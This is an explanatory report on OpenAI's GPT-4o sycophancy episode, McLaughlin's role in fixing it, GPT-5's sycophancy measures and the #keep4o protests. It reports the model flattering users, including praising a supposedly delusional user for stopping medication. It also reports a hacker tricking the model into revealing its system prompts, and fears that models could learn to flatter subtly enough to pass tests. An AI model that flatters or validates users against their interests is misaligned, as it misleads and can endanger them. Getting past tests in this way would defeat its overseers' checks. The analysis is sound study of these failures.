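# Aidan McLaughlin on how AI models should treat users: sycophancy, warmth and the GPT-4o debate

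## McLaughlin's work at OpenAI and his views before April 2025

Aidan McLaughlin is a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He works on how the company's AI models behave toward users, and he posts about that work on X. Some of his posts became part of a long dispute over GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, launched GPT-5 as the model's successor that August, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

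Much of the dispute concerns sycophancy, which users also call "glazing": a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. Critics thought GPT-4o told people what they wanted to hear. Its defenders, who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, valued its company and objected when OpenAI took it away. McLaughlin took part as someone who shapes such models, but he did not speak for OpenAI as a whole. Journalists and commentators have quoted few of his statements on the subject, so it is easy to mistake the opinions of his employer or colleagues for his own.

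### From founder to model designer

McLaughlin came to OpenAI from a startup. He writes on his personal page that he led the Topology Research Corporation, which runs an investment fund based on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He also created AidanBench, a test of creativity in language models, with James Campbell and Anuja Uppuluri, and worked anonymously on the chess program Leela Chess Zero from 2018 to 2020. In an interview on the technology talk show TBPN (2025), he said that as a founder he had worked a lot with AI companies' programming interfaces, which let outside software send requests to a model. He thought many founders had passed up good products because they feared being called a "wrapper company", an insult for a business that merely repackages someone else's model.

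He was critical of OpenAI's products at the time. On 4 December 2024 he posted a joking comparison of the leading labs, preserved by the account-tracking site SuperX, in which he credited OpenAI's competitor Anthropic with "the single best model by wide margin" and wrote that "gpt-4o sucks". He complained about quality, price and OpenAI's treatment of startups, but did not mention flattery.

Forty days later, on 13 January 2025, he announced that he had joined OpenAI "to work on model design". He compared the work to shooting an arrow into space, where "degree differences in aim add to million-lightyear-apart destinations". He wrote that he would work on "agi character and capabilities" and that "getting this right is cosmically important".

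He explained the comparison on TBPN, when a host asked whether tariffs and other political news seemed trivial beside the coming of powerful AI. McLaughlin answered that small differences in the conditions under which AGI arrives, including the politics of the time and who holds capital, could compound into enormous differences later. He said future systems might become robust to human will, but he did not think this made the starting conditions unimportant. The argument depends on early choices persisting, as an arrow's direction does in empty space, but a company can retrain or replace a model. McLaughlin did not say which features of a model's character he expected to last.

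McLaughlin described model design as work on the models' behavior, "the way the models act", on the experience of using them, and on making them more capable generally. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a July 2025 account of sycophancy at OpenAI, still calls him a model designer. By the end of October 2025 his X profile read "research scientist". His personal page describes his current work as research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, and credits him with helping to train GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5. The page is undated, but its mention of GPT-5.5 places it in 2026, and no later statement of his role has turned up.

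### How an assistant gets its manner

The change of title is smaller than it looks, because reinforcement learning is one of the main tools labs use to shape how a model treats users. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, and at that point it has no settled way of treating anybody. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce five more questions, since both patterns occur in what people write.

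Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually starts by training the model to imitate ideal answers that people have written or selected for sample requests. If those answers tend to open with a kind word, the model's answers will too.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from an automatic check, as with a sum that has one right answer, or from users pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Often it comes from a preference model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This process can produce flattery even if nobody asks for it. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic study, based on 266 common misconceptions, in which preference models often favored a well-written answer that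 agreed with the user's mistake over a more accurate one.

Labs can combine several signals, and the result then depends heavily on how they are weighted. In an invented example, one signal measures accuracy and another measures user approval, each from 0 to 1. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy carries only 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever approval has more than about 44 percent of the weight, even though neither signal is unreasonable on its own.

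The last layer is the system prompt (McLaughlin calls it the "system message"), a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. A company can edit it quickly because this doesn't change the trained model, and one changed sentence can alter the tone of many conversations at once. A user who notices that ChatGPT has started to gush cannot tell from the replies alone whether the training or the prompt is the cause, an uncertainty that mattered in April 2025.

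McLaughlin writes on his page that he wants to scale post-training and human feedback until they use as much computing power as the initial training on text. If labs do that, the choice of what to reward will shape a model more than it does now.

### The TBPN interview of 1 April 2025

The TBPN interview, held a little over three weeks before the faulty update, is the fullest record of McLaughlin's taste in models from this period. TBPN was independent then. OpenAI bought it a year later, as Fidji Simo announced to staff in *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (2026). The show's machine-made transcript garbles some words (GPT-4.5 appears as "Jib D 4.5"), but TBPN Digest's written summary, *OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin on model naming chaos* (2025), matches it on the main points.

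McLaughlin volunteered that he used GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI had released that February. He said it was his "daily driver" for casual conversation, that he felt closer to it than to earlier models, and that it seemed more alive. Its humor had first convinced him that it was a step up. While testing it inside the company, he thought its "green texts", short comic stories told in clipped lines, were great. Its longer jokes were still structured like jokes but had punch lines that made no sense to him, though he added that he would do worse himself with only 500 words to think and write in. He hoped that a model that could reliably make people laugh would bring joy into the world. After the hosts imagined people generating perfect jokes all day, he joked that humor might turn out to be "the ultimate addiction".

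OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.5 on similar grounds. *Introducing GPT-4.5* shows sample replies to someone who has failed a test. One is a numbered list of advice, from drawing up a study plan to forgiving oneself. The company claimed that GPT-4.5 had greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence, and invited further conversation when appropriate.

He mentioned GPT-4.5 at the end of an answer about older models. The hosts had asked whether he had ever formed an emotional bond with a model that was now gone, and he named Claude 3 Opus, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He said he had coined the phrase "big model smell" when it came out, for a quality that he thought academic benchmarks miss. He was confident that in a blind test against other models with equal scores, he could pick out Claude 3 Opus much more often than chance would allow. He expected the difference to show when a user pushed the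 models to extremes, with very long inputs, unfamiliar hard problems or long independent tasks, but not when a user asked for a recipe. He therefore thought benchmark designers should test models at those extremes.

He reported no such blind test, so his claim rests on his own taste and is hard to check. It does make it plausible that a benchmark that scores correct answers won't measure charm, or flattery either unless someone builds a test for it.

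McLaughlin was also optimistic about people confiding in models. He called them "great colleagues, great therapists" and said people who talked to them about their lives could become really well adjusted. He gave no evidence for this. The interview did not cover sycophancy, including the possibility that a model might take the user's side too readily, and no statement by him on the subject from before late April 2025 has been found.

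McLaughlin said that some safety work and testing help a company move fast, paraphrasing from memory a racing driver's remark that a surprising number of people in Formula One think brakes are for slowing down. He thought the amount of this work should grow with the models' expected impact, and he praised OpenAI's leadership for managing this well. He also said that models can have behaviors their makers were not aware of, and that working those out before release is "an important science".

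He gave more time to model welfare, the idea that the well-being of AI systems might deserve concern, and said this was his own view, not his company's. He did not think existing systems felt pain, and he called their welfare "not at all a concern" at present. He argued for starting early, before systems become complex enough for their internal states to matter. He also gave a practical reason, that models in a good emotional state might help people more. Videos of people kicking robot dogs bothered him, and on 8 March he had posted that he found "robot-pushing really disturbing".

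In October 2025, McLaughlin wrote that he thinks less of the intelligence of anyone who believes in qualia, the felt qualities of experience, or in the "hard problem" of explaining consciousness. He then narrowed this to people who believe that a being without consciousness could pass every experimental test for a normal person. His concern for models is therefore probably not based on the idea that they have an inner life that experiments cannot detect, but he has not explained its basis.

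### Warmth, sycophancy and attachment

McLaughlin's remarks on TBPN were mostly about liveliness and warmth. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone, and it can come with or without sycophancy. Suppose a user writes, "I failed my statistics exam. I only studied for one evening, but the exam was unfair, wasn't it?" A warm and honest reply might be, "I'm sorry, that's a miserable result. One evening is very little for statistics, though, and I suspect that explains it better than the exam does. Shall we plan for the retake?" A warm and sycophantic reply could offer the same sympathy and then say, "You clearly know this material, and an exam that fails someone like you is unfair." A cold and honest reply would be, "One evening was not enough. Nothing you describe shows that the exam was unfair."

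The honest replies make the same judgment in different tones. Only one of the two warm replies gives the user anything to act on. A reply can also be sycophantic without being warm, as a curt "Yes, it was unfair" would be.

Attachment, by contrast, is a user's emotional bond with a particular model. McLaughlin's fondness for Claude 3 Opus is a mild example. People can become attached to a model that flatters them or to one that argues with them, so the strength of the bond is poor evidence of whether the model flatters or argues.

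### The Model Spec's rule

Before April 2025, OpenAI already had a written position on these questions in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, first published in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), dated 12 February, announced a major update that stressed customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom. The new version ran to 63 pages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* highlighted the company's wish to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

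Georgetown Law quotes the rule at length in its account of the April episode. The rule is headed "don't be sycophantic" and states that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not vary with how the user phrases the question. If users state their own view, the assistant may ask about it or empathize with their reasons for holding it, but should not change its position just to agree. On subjective questions, it should explain its assumptions and reasoning. When users ask for criticism of their work, it should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Because the rule allows empathy, it permits the warm and honest reply about the exam.

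The prohibition still stood in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026), the company's most recent explanation of the Spec found for this report. It lists avoiding sycophancy and "context-appropriate warmth" among the Spec's defaults, meaning how a model should behave when nobody has asked for something else. OpenAI says tone and style can shift with hints in the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction. A user who writes tenderly may therefore get a tender answer, but should not get different facts without explicitly asking for them. OpenAI separately says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent in the product that does the user no good.

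OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models actually do, so a model may not yet follow a published rule. The company acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the Spec, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. It says it treats such a contradiction as "a serious bug", to be fixed by changing either the model's behavior or the Spec.

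## April and May 2025: the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and its withdrawal

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that broke a rule against sycophancy the company had already published. The rollout finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". He also conceded that the model still "glazes too much" and promised a fix, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI said little else about the update. It mentioned changes to how the model saves memories, better science and mathematics, and conversations that moved more actively toward "productive results".

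Users soon posted screenshots on X and Reddit. In one, a Reddit user asked about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced GPT-4o's reply, which called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The user said the model also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

Other replies were dangerous. The X account @AISafetyMemes wrote to ChatGPT as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because they believed the family was causing radio signals to come through the walls. ChatGPT praised the writer for taking control of their life and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025) printed the exchange, and VentureBeat later noted that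 the user was pretending to have delusions. The model had no way to detect the pretense, and a person in a real psychosis might have typed the same words.

Screenshots don't show how often a model behaves like this, since people post the most striking ones. But OpenAI could see feedback from across the product, and on the night of Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He said fixes would follow that day and that week. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

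### McLaughlin's "first fix"

McLaughlin announced the prompt change on X on Monday 28 April. VentureBeat quotes him as writing that "last night we rolled out our first fix to remedy 4o's glazing/sycophancy". He said OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" but had "found an antidote". He said GPT-4o should be "slightly better rn" (right now) and should keep improving over the week.

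OpenAI had not published either version of the system message. Willison asked whether anyone had extracted both, and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had done so by tricking the model into revealing them. Willison published a comparison on 29 April. CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), a page from Pliny's collection of leaked prompts, contains the full wording of the personality instructions.

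In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation, "match the user's vibe" and show "genuine curiosity". OpenAI replaced this with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly", be direct, "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and show professionalism and "grounded honesty". The rules on follow-up questions and images stayed almost the same, so the edit mainly changed how the model should treat people.

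The old wording was an instruction to mirror the user, not to flatter them. Mirroring is harmless when someone wants a recipe, but it is risky when someone is angry or deluded, because it is hard to match a person's tone about a belief without seeming to share it. The new wording keeps the instruction to be warm and adds a separate one to be honest, much as the Model Spec does.

OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the trouble, and that the new prompt was a temporary measure while the company rolled back the model. Willison, who had at first blamed the line, later added a correction to his post. The line was also older than the update. It appears in *gpt4o tasks and automation 03272025* (2025), a leaked GPT-4o prompt dated 27 March, and nearly word for word in CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (2025), a prompt for two other OpenAI models.

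### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that the resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison found this post relatively thin and was much happier with the one that followed on 2 May.

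In that second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to training. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

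Thumbs ratings are an obvious possible source of flattery, because the person who rates the answer is the person it flatters. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). Schulman thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, and said that the choice of rater was "important and understudied". Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict the thumbs ratings, and that this model gave high scores too easily. He argued that training with several rewards will always increase whichever is easiest to increase.

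Because the result depends on how the signals are weighted, changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. In another invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their weighted totals are:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
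| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than a third of the weight. If approval starts at 0.25 and engineers are considering two changes that would each add 0.05, either change alone raises it to 0.30, and the honest answer still scores higher. Both together raise it to 0.35, and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and changes to memory or data would not add up so neatly, but the example matches the company's description of changes that looked good individually and went wrong in combination.

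### Whether both accounts can be true

McLaughlin blamed the system message, which OpenAI did not list among the causes it gave on 2 May. The two accounts are compatible if the prompt worsened a problem in the trained model. A model that already tends to please people may take an instruction to match their mood much further than its predecessor did. The old prompt would then have had "unintended behavior effects" specifically with the April model, and replacing it would have helped without removing the model's tendency to please.

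McLaughlin's wording is consistent with this. He called the edit a first fix, expected only a slight improvement, and did not say that the prompt was the sole cause. OpenAI claimed more for the edit than he did, writing that it had mitigated "much of the negative impact".

His post still doesn't explain the whole episode well. "Originally launched with" suggests that the message was new, but its most suspicious line was at least a month old, and "antidote" overstates what was a stopgap. OpenAI later replaced the model itself, which would have been unnecessary if a better prompt had fixed the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a company can't simply switch it off with instructions. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, made a similar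 point in a Reddit Q&A after the rollback. According to VentureBeat's summary, she considered system prompts too blunt for teaching a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully.

McLaughlin probably wrote before the company had a diagnosis. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes teams gathering in an improvised war room that same Monday to find out what had gone wrong. The teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. No later post by McLaughlin about the cause has turned up. His account is good evidence of what OpenAI changed on Sunday night, but much weaker evidence of why the model had been flattering people.

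### Why nobody stopped the release

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Before a release, it ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Its experts also tried the model by hand, and an A/B test compared the responses of a small number of users given the new model with those of people using the existing version.

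None of the automated tests that OpenAI required before deployment tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse, given that OpenAI had instructed the model in its Model Spec not to be sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

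People in the A/B test liked the new version, but a test of this kind records how people react to an answer and whether they come back, so it can easily miss harm that comes later or affects only a few people. The person with the gag-gift business would presumably have liked the new version too, at least until they lost the $30,000. According to Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend*, users were leaving thousands of five-star reviews for ChatGPT even during the outcry.

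The test may also have helped cause the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. Picking the version users like best rewards flattery even if nobody has trained for it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a later essay on the episode, argues more broadly that companies that choose updates this way will end up optimizing their models to keep users, whether or not they mean to.

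OpenAI says that experienced model designers tried the model by hand, in what it calls "vibe checks", and that some of them said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. By its account, this testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company went with the good numbers over these impressions, and on 2 May called that "the wrong call".

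According to the newspaper, a member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate if nobody entered that discussion in the formal test results, but then the people who decided on the release had access to a clearer warning than "slightly off" implies. McLaughlin was a model designer at the time. No source records whether he tested HH or what he thought of it before the release.

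### The critics and OpenAI's promises

Emmett Shear, who had been OpenAI's interim chief executive for about three days in November 2023, doubted that only one company was making this mistake. He wrote that labs tell their models to please people "at all costs" and so turn them into "suck-ups". He called this "just the inevitable result" of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, and saw it in Microsoft's Copilot too. "Inevitable" goes too far if OpenAI is right that its main reward signal had previously held sycophancy in check. But Shear was right that companies face pressure toward sycophancy whenever they let users' immediate approval decide which answers or versions to favor, and they have to keep resisting it.

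On 29 April, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it promised that concerns about a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH would have formally counted in the launch decision. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings or A/B tests, and it did not say who would make the final decision when experts disagreed with the metrics.

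Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distrusted the incentives behind such decisions. Platformer quotes him as saying that algorithms at companies such as YouTube and TikTok tend to be "myopic and greedy far beyond what maximizes shareholder value", because the companies chase short-term measures of success. OpenAI's turn to long-term satisfaction partly addresses this problem. But a person can be satisfied with a flatterer for a long time, so pursuing the new goal could still fail to serve the user's interests.

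Lambert thought too many people were attributing a simple error in training and evaluation to malice. He had talked with people who train model behavior at several labs, and concluded that keeping users hooked "isn't remotely on their radar". He thought OpenAI had trained on user data without enough controls, and had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests. But he praised the company for having a Model Spec that outsiders could judge the failure against, and for its unusually informative account of how it releases models.

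Hill and Valentino-DeVries complicate his defense by reporting that, by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for its product team. Both accounts can be true, since the people who train a model may not think about retention while the people who choose which version to release do. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI set out to build a flattering model, but there is good evidence that the company selected one partly because it used a measure that rewards flattery.

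Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was most troubled that the company had released a model whose behavior clearly contradicted its own Spec. He told Sharon Goldman, for *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), that he doubted OpenAI could simply train the problem away. A lab trying to teach a model not to flatter might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, had the same fear. He said people had noticed GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and he expected later systems to flatter more skillfully.

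OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to check more broadly whether its models follow the Spec. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, might let volunteers try some updates early, and would publish the known limitations of even small updates. These were sensible responses to the failures it had described, but they do less to address Adler's worry, because a test made from crude examples might pass a model that flatters subtly. On 8 May, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and whether the rollback had really solved the problem. Almost three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

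The rollback only partly fixed the problem. The restored version, which employees called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described its behavior as more balanced. But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the sycophantic versions he meant. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already been getting strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

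Some users had liked the personality OpenAI withdrew. Jang said on Reddit that they found its outgoing, emoji-filled style creative and even inspiring, especially for brainstorming, while others found it cringeworthy. She did not want to force one tone on everyone, and suggested that OpenAI would probably offer a choice of personalities.

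## August 2025: GPT-5 launches and users ask for GPT-4o back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a little over three months after the rollback, and presented it partly as a model that would flatter users less. McLaughlin wrote on X that he had spent the previous few months working hard to reduce the model's sycophancy, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a series of newsletter posts on the launch. He added that GPT-5 was the first OpenAI model he really trusted to "push back" and point out when he was doing something dumb.

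By implication, he had not fully trusted GPT-4.5 to do this, although in April he had called it his daily driver and said he felt close to it. He did not say whether he wanted GPT-5 to be less warm as well as more candid.

Wyatt Walls, who tests chatbots and posts the results, answered with effusive praise that included a promise to speak "clearly, and without flattery". McLaughlin recognized GPT-4o's style and replied that he was "sleeping well at night knowing 4o wrote this lol". Walls then continued the conversation with GPT-5. It told him that his proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, had "serious, concrete errors", and blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

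In another post listing "fast facts" about GPT-5, McLaughlin claimed it had the best writing quality of any model and called it "Way less sycophantic". Mowshowitz asked, "than what?" The question was fair, because a model could be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still be sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) includes McLaughlin in a list of hundreds of contributors, but the list does not describe their work. His own post is therefore the main evidence of his part in reducing sycophancy. No post by him about the users who missed GPT-4o has turned up.

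### How OpenAI measured the change

GPT-5 was several models under one name. A fast model replaced GPT-4o, a slower "thinking" model reasoned before answering, and a component called a router chose between them for each request. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the models' safety tests, describes how the company reduced sycophancy in post-training. OpenAI took conversations typical of real use, scored the models' replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal that penalized it. In April, a reward signal based on users' ratings had helped to produce flattery.

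OpenAI then tested the models in two ways. The first used a fixed set of prompts that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad reply. Lower scores were better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the thinking model 0.040. The launch post's figures, a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent, evidently come from the same test. OpenAI had chosen prompts that invite sycophancy, so the 14.5 percent figure does not measure how often GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary use.

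For the second test, OpenAI randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. This test is closer to what people experienced, but OpenAI called the measurement preliminary. It also did not give the underlying rates, so the 69 percent fall could be from 10 percent of replies to 3.1 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.31 percent.

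Mowshowitz welcomed the improvement but, like Adler after the April rollback, feared that penalizing obvious flattery would teach a model to flatter more subtly. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this happened, because a scorer that misses subtle flattery in training could also miss it in testing. The company didn't say whether it had used the same scorer for both.

Walls ran a small test of his own, asking each model five times to mark a fake proof of the Hodge conjecture out of 10. Another AI model had written the proof. GPT-4o gave an average of 6.5, and GPT-5, with thinking turned off, gave 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave 2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 0. The test measures mathematical skill as well as sycophancy, since a model might give a high mark because it can't find the error. Still, the results agree with OpenAI's and suggest that competitors were already doing better.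 Mowshowitz thought the fast model was "still rather sycophantic".

### GPT-4o disappears for a few days

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all". As soon as an account received GPT-5, its user lost access to the older models, and existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5.

The router also broke for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI cut how often paying users could use the thinking model, without making clear that the limit was temporary. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Others had lost a way of working they relied on, or what felt like a companion.

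On Friday 8 August, Altman announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it. By Tuesday 12 August, all paying users could select it again, but free users could not. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Altman also admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, though he maintained that GPT-5 performed better in most ways. In a longer post, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users "depended on in their workflows". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *OpenAI to Improve GPT-5 with Lessons from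 GPT-4o Backlash* that not keeping GPT-4o available at least for a time "was a miss".

### Who protested, and why

Lai (2026) examined the protesters' reasons in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, using 1,482 English-language X posts tagged #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers coded every post by theme. They found attachment in 402 posts (27 percent) and practical dependence, such as having built GPT-4o into one's work, in 192 (13 percent). Both themes appeared in 93 posts.

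That leaves 309 posts with attachment alone, 99 with practical dependence alone, and 981 with neither. The two themes appear together more often than they would by chance, which would produce about 52 such posts. Some of this may be because longer posts have room for more themes. But some people clearly didn't separate the two, like the user who called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business".

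Other users described the model as an individual. One had named a GPT-4o companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai thinks this helps explain why few people talked about moving to another company's chatbot. If the companion existed only in GPT-4o, users could get it back only by persuading OpenAI to restore the model.

The protest was also about choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai searched the posts for words about losing a choice and for words about users' rights, consent or a say in decisions. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9 percent of the rest. It appeared in 51.6 percent of the posts with the most coercive terms, such as "forced", but Lai treats this figure as suggestive because there were only 31 such posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more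 likely to express grief or friendship, which suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model caused anger separate from users' attachment to it.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90 percent of them from X. Attachment was the main theme in 58 of the Japanese posts (78 percent) and 29 of the English ones (38 percent). English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticized its conduct. Naito attributes the gap to Japanese culture's stronger sense of the self as bound up with other people, but did not measure this in the people who posted. Different kinds of users may have posted about the topic in each language.

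Naito and GPT-5's thinking model coded the posts independently. Their codes matched on 82 percent of the posts, and Naito decided the rest.

The two studies are evidence of what the protesters cared about, but they can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, almost four posts each on average, and people who join a campaign to keep a model are bound to like it more than most users do.

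Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, published some of its evaluators' preferences between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, with their reasons. One evaluator preferred GPT-5 because they wanted practical advice and GPT-4o had offered only validation.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

OpenAI had good reason to expect some of this. In March 2025 it had published research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT. The research combined an automated analysis of millions of conversations with a four-week trial of about a thousand people. Strong signs of emotional engagement were rare and concentrated in a small group of users. In its 2 May post on the faulty update, OpenAI acknowledged that people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and called emotional over-reliance a safety concern. Altman wrote in August that the company had been closely tracking attachment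 "for the past year or so".

OpenAI also had warnings from outside the company. Lai cites earlier research on Replika, a companion app whose users grieved when the company removed its romantic features in 2023. On 2 August, five days before the launch, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models. Platformer called the event a preview of what AI labs should now expect. OpenAI itself acknowledged in the GPT-5 launch post that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction.

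The scale was harder to predict. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and distress appeared to be uncommon, and that it was still working out how to measure them. But even a small share of ChatGPT's users could fill a Reddit forum. If one in a thousand had a strong bond with GPT-4o, that would be 700,000 people.

OpenAI could have avoided the worst of the backlash, even without accurately predicting users' reaction, by keeping GPT-4o available alongside GPT-5 for a few months, giving people time to compare them. Platformer recommended that all labs offer such an overlap, except when a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Users would still have been attached to GPT-4o, but they could not have complained that they had no warning or choice.

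### Did users want their flatterer back?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the protest might be a good sign. Mowshowitz quotes his comment on the many Reddit users begging for GPT-4o: "This is what I'd expect to see if OpenAI had made general progress" against sycophancy and manipulation. If so, Yudkowsky wrote, OpenAI had made the right choice. He also warned other companies against wanting such devotion. Their users were falling in love with "an alien that your corporate schedule says you plan to kill", and he feared that one of them might eventually become violent after an update.

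Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly that these users "wanted their sycophant back" and that OpenAI had "caved". He would have preferred the company not to give in, though he agreed that it had little choice by then. He also blamed OpenAI for giving no warning and for making GPT-5 curt.

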